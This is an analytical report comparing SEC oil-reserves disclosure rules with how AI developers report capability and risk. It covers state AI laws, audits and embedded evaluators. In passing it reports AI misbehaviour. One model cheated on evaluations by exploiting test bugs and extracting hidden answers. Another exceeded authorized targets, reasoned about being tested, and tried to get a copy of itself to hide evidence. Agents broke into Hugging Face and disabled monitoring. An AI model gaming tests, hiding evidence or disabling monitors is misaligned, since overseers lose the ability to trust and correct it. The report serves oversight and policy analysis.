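### The 2026 review

On 13 January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the main set of rules on what companies must disclose outside their financial statements. According to DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026), he thought companies were publishing so much immaterial information that it could hide what matters. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reported that in February a senior official also invited comments on Regulation S-X and asked for specific cuts and data on costs. The whole reserves regime was therefore open to comment, since the reserves disclosures are in Subpart 1200 of Regulation S-K and Rule 4-10 is in Regulation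 S-X.

The oil industry's main trade association replied on 13 April. The American Petroleum Institute (2026) asked the SEC to:

- remove, or make optional, the tables of wells drilled, current drilling, well counts and acreage (Items 1205, 1206 and 1208)
- delete the disclosure of commitments to deliver fixed quantities of oil and gas (Item 1207)
- let companies combine countries or continents that each hold less than 15% of their reserves
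- simplify, replace or abolish the standardized measure

It did not ask for any change to the definition of proved reserves or to the five-year limit. It argued that investors already focus on proved reserves, including undeveloped ones, and on development plans.

The institute has a good case on acreage and well counts. These disclosures made sense when each well was a separate gamble, but a shale company drills dozens of similar wells from one site, and 1,000 acres of good rock can be worth more than 50,000 acres of poor rock. The table of wells drilled is more useful, because an outsider can compare it with the number a company would need to drill to meet its five-year plan. Losing the table would do limited harm, though, as long as companies still disclose how many undeveloped barrels they convert to developed reserves each year.

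Letting companies combine regions is a worse idea. Gorgon held about 3% of Shell's reserves, and a company already has to report a country separately only if it holds at least 15% of the company's reserves, which hides a field of that size. If companies could also combine figures for different continents, analysts would be even less likely to spot a booking like it.

The institute objected that the standardized measure swings with prices, relies on prescribed assumptions and "does not reflect how management evaluates asset performance". All three points are true, but the last is also why the measure is useful, since managers can't choose its prices or discount rate. The institute suggested that a "principles-based approach" might replace it, which would return those choices to the companies. Miller Energy shows what a company can do with them, although it also shows that a standardized figure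 can be misused.

Investors and their advocates also wrote to the SEC. The SEC's *Comments on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* lists comments from the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, the retirement fund manager TIAA with its subsidiary Nuveen, the Principles for Responsible Investment and the campaign group Better Markets. They were responding to a review of the whole regulation, of which the oil and gas rules are a small part.

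By late November 2026 the SEC had proposed no change to the reserves rules. Its proposal of 13 November deals with executives' pay, and none of the rules it would amend, as listed in the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), are in Subpart 1200. According to Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026), the SEC was still working on a further proposal, which will cover disclosures about business, risk and governance. The institute's requests are most likely to appear in that proposal.

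An earlier proposal may affect reserves figures sooner. In May the SEC proposed raising the threshold for the category of company subject to its strictest rules from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) explains that companies below the threshold would not need an auditor to attest to their internal controls over financial reporting. Many mid-sized shale producers would fall below it. Their auditors would still audit the accounts, including the depletion charge, but would no longer have to give an opinion on the controls behind it.

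## What the reserves definition offers for AI capability and risk estimates

American oil companies will probably keep measuring their reserves against a single definition, whatever comes of the SEC's review. AI developers have no equivalent definition for their published claims about what their models can do and how dangerous they are. Each developer largely picks its own tests and defines its own danger levels. The comparison with oil reserves is this report's own, and none of the AI laws and company documents below refers to the SEC's rules.

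### What AI developers publish

Developers and the groups that test their models publish four main kinds of claim:

- Benchmark scores give the share of a set of test problems that a model solves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model of September 2026, the company claimed 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. It also claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out.
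- Time horizons give the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best known come from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a time horizon isn't how long the model itself runs.
- Threshold statements place a model at a danger level that the developer has defined. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated its GPT-5.6 models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement.
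- Overall risk ratings say whether a model is safe enough to release once the developer has added safeguards. OpenAI judged in the same document that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

The public probably cares most about the overall risk rating, which is also the hardest to check. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a benchmark, but the rating also depends on guesses about who will attack the safeguards and how hard they will try.

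### What the laws say about accuracy

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with stricter rules for large developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a weapons attack or an unsupervised cyberattack.

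A developer is not liable if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Legislators added this exception while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, to $1 million per violation.

New York's law uses almost the same words. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the Act gives private citizens no right to sue (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Shell paid the SEC $120 million, 40 times the maximum for a later violation, and its shareholders recovered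 far more through lawsuits.

The European Union has taken a different route with the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company that follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to test its models with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and send a "Model Report" to the EU's AI Office before release. In the report, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe how it ran and scored its tests.

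The American laws leave two large gaps. Their bans on false statements cover catastrophic risk but not general capability, so they don't apply to an inflated puzzle score, although ordinary advertising and securities law may. They also don't define what would make a statement true. The SEC could show that Shell's figures were false because Rule 4-10 defined proved reserves. To show that a developer had wrongly placed its model below "High", a regulator would have to use the developer's own definition of "High", much like auditing Shell against Shell's guidelines. Legislators in both states wrote that the public needs mandatory, standardized and objective reporting, but they standardized the report's headings and left the tests to the developers.

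### A stated confidence level

When engineers estimate reserves using probabilities, a proved figure is one that recovery has a 90% chance of reaching. METR reports a similar measure of uncertainty with its time horizons. It estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement".

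Benchmark scores and safety results often appear without a range, even when one would change how readers interpret them. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. It announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. How reassuring the 0% is depends on the number of runs. At the usual 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 clean runs, or 0.3% after 1,000. It is also unclear from OpenAI's sentence whether Astra ran without safeguards, as Sol did.

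In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
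| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | n/a |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model. It had to discard so much data in the middle case that several of its most informative long tasks had no results left, and the upper limit of 11,400 hours is almost six years of full-time work. The interval of 5 to 40 hours spans a factor of 8, while the choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. A confidence interval mostly reflects chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled, and it does not measure whether the scoring rule was right.

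Suppose, though, that the standard method were sound and a rule required the developer to publish a single "proved" time horizon, as the SEC requires a single proved reserves figure. Treating each half of the interval as half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives rough equivalents of the engineers' categories:

- P90: 6.6 hours
- P50: 11.3 hours
- P10: 26 hours

The low end of the estimate is the relevant figure for a customer who wants to know what the model can be relied on to do. There is only about a 10% chance that its true horizon is under 6.6 hours, and about a 2.5% chance that it is under 5. So a cautious capability claim would be 5 or 6.6 hours, just as a cautious oil company books its P90.

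Suppose the developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model with a horizon above 20 hours. On the same assumptions, there is a 19% chance that this model exceeds that threshold. The high end of the estimate matters most for misuse risk, so a cautious safety claim would be that the horizon may be as long as 40 hours. If the rule let the developer publish only the proved figure, the developer could truthfully report 5 hours, a quarter of its threshold, and skip the safeguards.

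A single proved figure therefore can't serve both purposes. The SEC could use one because it was mainly worried about companies overstating their reserves. An AI developer has reasons to overstate a model's abilities to customers and understate them to regulators, and it can do both at the same time. A rule for AI would need to use the low end of the estimated range for marketing claims and the high end for safety claims.

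The high end is useful only when the measurement is reasonably good. If a regulator had mechanically used the high end of METR's middle estimate, it would have treated Sol as able to do nearly six years of work, and every later model with messy data would cross the threshold too. METR instead relied on other evidence and concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

When an oil field stops producing, anyone can compare its total output with the estimate. Nobody will ever count a model's true time horizon this way, so a developer's 90% confidence claims are much harder to check than a reserves engineer's, even years later.

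### Fixed test conditions

The main fixed condition in reserves estimates is the SEC's average price. The closest counterpart in AI testing is the harness, the software that gives the model a task, returns its actions and controls what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features the developer designed for its own model. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning.

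| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% understates the effect of the harness, since those scores come from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, the choice of harness changes the score by 45 points.

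The number that spread was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and TNW admitted that its own coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so. OpenAI knew how much this could matter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned Sol. Tripling 7.8% gives about 23%, which is still far below 99.9% but would have made a less dramatic headline. (The tripling may have been on a different set of puzzles, so this is only a rough guide.)

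This part of the reserves regime transfers best. ARC Prize says it will now report results from both harnesses and label each one, which is better than the SEC's rule on prices, which allows but doesn't require a company to publish its reserves at other prices. The labels need a lot of detail, however. METR thinks the prompts in its test setup and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two laboratories could both report "time horizon, cheating counted as failure" and still have run different tests.

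Capability estimates also need a label for their scoring rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of how developers draw out their models' full abilities, mentions tests that report "pass@5", which normally means the model gets credit if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will pass 67% of the time under this rule (1 − 0.8⁵). Both numbers are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a failed attempt has consequences for the user.

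Standard conditions are a poor guide to danger, though. The standard price reduced ExxonMobil's reserves at Kearl to zero while the mine was still producing, and the Standard harness similarly understates what Astra can do for someone who sets it up well. An attacker will use the best setup available, so the EU Code asks companies to match their testing to the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model, including the tools and extra training those people could add. This makes results less comparable between companies, but that seems worth accepting for a question about danger, provided the company also reports the standard result.

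### Admissible evidence

Under the SEC's current rules, which companies first applied to their reserves at the end of 2009, an oil company can support its proved reserves with any "reliable technology". This means a method that field tests have shown to give consistent, repeatable results in the same or similar rock. The company has to show that the method works before relying on its results.

METR's task suite would fail this test for Sol, and METR more or less says so. An estimate above 270 hours lies well outside the range where METR trusts the suite, and one change in scoring drastically altered the result. METR based its conclusion about automated research on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Reservoir engineers would recognise this as an estimate by analogy, and it has the same weakness. A trend is decent evidence about an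 ordinary new model, but it can't reveal a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind a safety test most needs to catch.

AI testing also needs different standards for different conclusions. A model that breaks into a well-defended system during a test has shown that it can. If it fails, it may be incapable, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have held back. Drilling is similar in that a flowing well proves there is oil, while a dry hole proves little about the rock a mile away. But a model, unlike a reservoir, can notice that it is being tested. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

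A rule should therefore require more evidence from a developer that says its model is below a threshold than from one that says its model is above it. Signatories to the EU Code must use testing methods that minimise both "under-elicitation", the failure to draw out what a model can do, and deception by the model. Neither American law sets such a standard.

METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a clean result is admissible but weak evidence of safety. It is hard to see how a rule could account for this except by requiring the developer to explain how it would have noticed if the model had been hiding something.

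The Code requires some raw material that an outsider can read. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more, and it would need to when a score looks surprisingly good. Developers publishing under the American laws may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

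### Separate classes for less certain claims

OpenAI moved through something like the possible, probable and proved classes in the summer of 2026, without having names for them:

| Date | What OpenAI wrote about Astra and "Critical" cyber capability |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that the model has it |
| 18 August | "Preliminary evidence" that the model "may meet" the threshold |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold |

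OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so even a developer with good data has to use judgement.

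On 7 August OpenAI had only preliminary evaluations and expert opinion about Astra, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra as one of two developments that had made OpenAI's work on safeguards more urgent. By the time of *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had run more tests and no longer expressed doubt.

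The SEC's old ban on reporting probable and possible reserves would have worked badly for AI risk, because reporting uncertain oil makes a company look richer, while reporting uncertain danger makes a developer look worse. If developers could report only what they were reasonably certain of, OpenAI would have stayed silent for 25 days about its most serious result, and perhaps had a reason to delay the tests that would settle the matter.

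The possible category should therefore be compulsory for danger claims, and developers should act on it. Oil companies' experience suggests that making it optional isn't enough. They have been allowed to disclose possible reserves since 2010, but few do, probably because they fear lawsuits. California's ban on misleading statements might similarly lead a developer's lawyers to advise publishing as little as possible about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception weakens the ban but reduces this problem, because a developer that says "cannot rule out" and turns out to be wrong has little to fear.

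"Cannot rule out" is also much vaguer than "possible", which engineers use for a chance of at least 10%. A developer could honestly say it can't rule something out whether the chance is 1% or 40%. It could also say so about every model it releases, and readers would soon stop paying attention. OpenAI's wording on GPT-5.6 is unclear in a different way. The system card says the company is "treating" the models as High, while the August post says it "assessed" earlier models at High, so an outsider can't tell whether it was equally sure in both cases.

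Attaching probabilities would at least give the classes a definite meaning, but it would take years to find out whether developers were assigning them honestly. Suppose "cannot rule out" meant a 10% chance that a model meets the threshold, and a developer used it for ten models. Even if the 10% was right, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten met the threshold. Large oil companies have hundreds of fields, and researchers still needed a decade of filings to assess their record.

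### A duty to revise

An oil company must use its next annual report to remove barrels that no longer qualify as reserves. The American AI laws have no rule as clear. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal model use, normally every three months. Neither law expressly requires a developer to correct its public report if it learns six months after release that its model is more dangerous than it reported.

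This gap matters more for AI than for oil because a model's measured abilities can rise without any change to the model, for example when someone finds a better harness or turns on two settings. The EU Code deals with this better by requiring signatories to keep the Model Report up to date and to leave a safety margin that allows for improvements in capability after the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been. Signatories also have to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold.

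The SEC's rules have no equivalent of that last requirement and would benefit from one. If Shell had been required to state in 1997 that the Gorgon booking depended on finding a buyer, it would have had much more difficulty keeping the gas on the books after deciding in 1999 that there was no market for more of it.

A revision is more useful if the developer also explains what changed. Canadian oil companies separate revisions due to new technical information from those due to price changes, and an AI developer could likewise separate revisions due to changes in the model from those due to a better test or a different scoring rule. The change log in the GPT-5.6 system card would be a natural place for this. Without such labels, a jump from 11.3 hours to over 270 would look like a huge advance in the technology, even though only METR's way of counting the cheating had changed.

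An annual cycle would be too slow. Astra went from a possible to a confirmed danger level in less than a month, so the duty should apply whenever the evidence changes materially.

### Whether to fix the definitions now

The best reason to set definitions early is that companies fight harder once they have something to lose, as small American oil producers did when they helped defeat a single accounting method for dry holes. AI developers already have a stake in flattering numbers. A company that has put 99.9% in a launch announcement has a reason to resist any rule that would have made it report 62.7%.

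Regulators also need definitions to enforce the laws they already have, as the Shell case shows. A measure has to stay the same for a long time before anyone can learn how accurate it is. Researchers could score 22 years of Norwegian production forecasts only because the government had collected them in the same form throughout.

However, a fixed definition can preserve a bad measure for decades. The SEC took 30 years to replace its 1978 definition, even though that definition handled pressure data and oil sands awkwardly. AI measures go out of date much faster. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and Astra had nearly saturated it by September. OpenAI said Astra had reached the limit of what FrontierMath's hardest tier, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench (a test of hacking skill) could measure. A law that defined dangerous capability by any of these tests would already be obsolete. ARC Prize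 says its benchmarks have to advance along with AI.

Developers would also train for an official test, perhaps without meaning to, and models that already look for hidden answers could look for its answers too. Oil companies likewise adapt to the SEC's definition, but the oil itself does not change in response.

Obsolescence is a convincing objection to requiring particular tests, but much less so to requiring a particular form of report. In the reserves rules, the general phrase "reasonable certainty" has survived since the engineers' definition of 1965, while the SEC had to replace or loosen specific clauses, such as the single-day price and the demand for certainty about distant undrilled locations. A rule for AI could require an interval, a named harness and scoring method, a class for unconfirmed dangers and a dated list of revisions, and leave the choice of benchmark open. Under such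 a rule, Sol's developer would have reported 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 and cheating counted as failure, along with the two other results and METR's warning that none of them is robust. METR voluntarily published nearly the same information.

A developer could follow such a rule correctly and still use an easy test. Shell overstated its reserves despite having detailed guidelines. Requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, as the EU Code does, limits this problem somewhat, but someone must still decide what counts as state of the art, and a court may be reluctant to overrule a company's experts. The rule could at least require a developer to explain why it dropped a test that it used for its previous model.

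Someone also has to keep the rule current. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. California's Department of Technology must review certain definitions annually from 2027, but those definitions only determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's new office looks better placed, since it can write rules and, from 2028, must report every year on any changes it thinks the Act needs.

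## What Shell's failed controls suggest for checking AI developers

Shell followed its own guidelines instead of the SEC's rule, and its reserves auditor reported to the managers he audited. Those managers had targets tied to the reserves figure, and they delayed correcting it in the hope that new reserves would make up the shortfall. The directors did not learn what staff knew. AI developers could fail in each of these ways too. Legislators and developers set up several checks during 2026, though few were operating by December.

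| Check | What it involves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of each large developer | In law; audits start in January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A public register of AI auditors, with rules on independence | In law; register due by January 2029 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | Voluntary; six companies signed on 29 September |
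| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff working inside the company | Access began in October |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Staff from four organisations, each with a set project | OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November |

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Accord is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that President Trump described it as "self-policing". The last two rows come from a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

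### Company guidelines in place of the rule

Like Shell's reserves auditor, Illinois's auditors may end up largely checking a company against its own standards. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says they will check whether a developer meets the Act's requirements for its "framework", the document that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act prescribes the framework's topics, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and the internal use of models. But the developer still decides how dangerous a model must be before stricter safeguards apply, so it could set that threshold very high and pass every audit.

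The Act does improve on Shell's case in one respect. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), whereas Shell explained its 1998 change in one vague sentence in its annual report. A developer that raised a danger threshold just before a launch would have to give its reasons while people still remembered the old threshold.

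The Accord leaves the standard to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the signatories will meet regularly to agree on best practices. This could still work, since the SEC took most of its 1978 definition from one written by the engineers' society. But that society was a professional body rather than a group of companies. The SEC could also enforce the definition once it had adopted it, whereas nobody can enforce what the AI companies agree among themselves.

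### Whom the reviewer answers to

An evaluator inside an AI company depends on it for access, and often for permission to publish. The terms vary a lot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | n/a | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Set by the project, with pre-approved employees | A handful of models and selected tests |
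| Publication | No prior approval, limited redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence | The same, and nothing on internal-only models |

METR has the strongest position of the three, with far more freedom to speak publicly than Shell's auditor had. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can ask for redactions only in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees.

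However, METR is the only evaluator on those terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic could therefore keep an awkward finding about biological weapons private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it limits disclosure because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold an evaluator's methods, but the case for withholding its conclusions is weak.

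Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the analogy works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams and six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Another difference is that bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, while no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's access.

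OpenAI's terms are narrower. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right.

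Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A reviewer working under these terms at Shell could not have published the staff's remark that Gorgon was "dodgy" without Shell's agreement, but could have looked for a sales contract, found none and published that. The restriction is therefore tolerable where documents exist, but much worse where the only evidence is what people remember.

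Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to accept, because outsiders would most want to read about models like those behind the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents that broke in were running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

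California's register will add some independence rules, but legislators loosened them before the bill became law. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. It is also unclear which audits the register will cover. In 2025, California Assembly staff described a covered audit as one that a state statute requires, and California's frontier AI law doesn't require any.

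Some important figures have had no outside reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, its AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed the main caveat, that its own models made the ratings. If those models caught every task Claude led but also wrongly counted a tenth of the others, the true figure for August would be about 18%. The same error would have produced a figure of at least 10% for February, so a constant error of this kind can't explain the rise, but a change in the grader or in how staff recorded their work could. An outside reviewer could settle this by rating a few hundred of the same tasks by hand.

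### Targets tied to the number

There is much less to report on what AI companies pay people for. Neither the Illinois audit nor the Accord deals with it directly, although an auditor could perhaps raise it under internal governance. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI had a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it deserves to be singled out.

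The pressure at Shell came mainly from the published reserves replacement ratio, and bonuses were probably a minor factor. At an AI company, the corresponding pressure comes from the launch date. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company has to build safeguards before selling it, so the testers know which result their colleagues want. Moving the testers out of the product team and publishing the launch date that applied when they gave their verdict would both help, and neither would cost much.

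Evaluators can have a stake too. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace but pays it nothing else. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Declining suggests that Goodfire does not feel great pressure to please OpenAI, but it still looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

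AI developers also have a version of this problem that oil companies don't. They train a model by rewarding it for high marks from a grader, which may be another program. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that, as this training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over users' instructions. In that case the model under test has a target tied to its own score, whereas at Shell the managers could shade an estimate but the reservoir at Gorgon had no goals.

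### Waiting for offsetting news

Shell's top managers waited nearly 23 months after the first written estimate of the problem before announcing it. Illinois will give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. The duty begins in January 2027.

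The 72-hour deadline is strict, but it probably applies only to events. A company that discovered its last risk estimate was too low might have nothing to report. Shell's case was similar, since no well had exploded and no field had stopped producing. The deadline also starts only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can find out late and still meet it. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control of its agents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before.

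Shell's managers justified the wait by offsetting the doubtful barrels with fuel gas they had not counted. AI developers routinely rely on a similar offset, because an overall risk rating weighs a model's dangerous abilities against the safeguards around it. If the safeguards turn out weaker than the company believed, the rating is wrong even though the model hasn't changed. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI disclosed this itself, whereas Shell did not disclose the collapse of its fuel gas estimate. Any earlier rating that relied on the monitoring still deserves another look.

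Outside evaluators help most when a manager puts off reporting a problem in the hope that next quarter's safeguards will make it immaterial. The manager can't easily wait if six people from METR have seen the same data and can publish without asking permission.

### What the board hears

The new arrangements are strongest in how they keep boards informed. Shell's audit committee relied on managers for its briefing, but each signatory to the Accord promises an independent board committee that hears directly from internal teams and outside evaluators. OpenAI has already specified some details. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints to it directly.

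However, an evaluator can only tell the directors about what it has seen. Transluce will look at tests for deception and manipulation, so it will have little to say about, for example, how well OpenAI isolates its hacking tests. The directors would need to ask which areas no outsider has examined.

Employees can also bring problems to light. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. A compulsory summary bypasses the kind of "unspoken rule" that van de Vijver blamed at Shell, but it won't help if employees are afraid to report. OpenAI recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The firings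 don't prove that OpenAI punished them for their views, but colleagues deciding whether to speak to an evaluator will have noticed.

### What reserves auditing relies on

Reserves auditors can draw on a trained profession, an agreed tolerance for error, raw data and the threat of legal action against clients that misreport their figures. AI evaluators have far more of some of these than others.

A trained profession of AI auditors is the control furthest from existing. A reserves auditor needs ten years' experience, and Illinois will set some competence requirements, but nobody has ten years' experience of evaluating models that can hack. California will require auditors to provide information, pay a fee and be independent. Accountants who meet certain conditions will be exempt from some of the requirements, which makes sense for independence but doesn't mean they can test a model. The SEC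 chose not to require reserves audits because there weren't enough engineers, and that reason applies even more strongly to AI. One evaluator, METR, is working inside Anthropic and preparing two assessments at OpenAI. It also assessed Google and Meta earlier in the year, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessments of four of the largest developers.

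The engineers' 10% tolerance can't apply directly to AI tests either. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and two honest testers each run the whole set once, their scores will differ by more than 5 points, or 10% of the expected score, about 44% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the chance of a gap larger than 10% falls to about 2%. A tolerance for AI would therefore have to depend on the size of the test, and would be more useful for general capability than for dangerous capability, where long tasks are expensive and tests are small. For danger thresholds, it might be better to check whether two evaluators reach the same verdict and to publish both verdicts when they differ.

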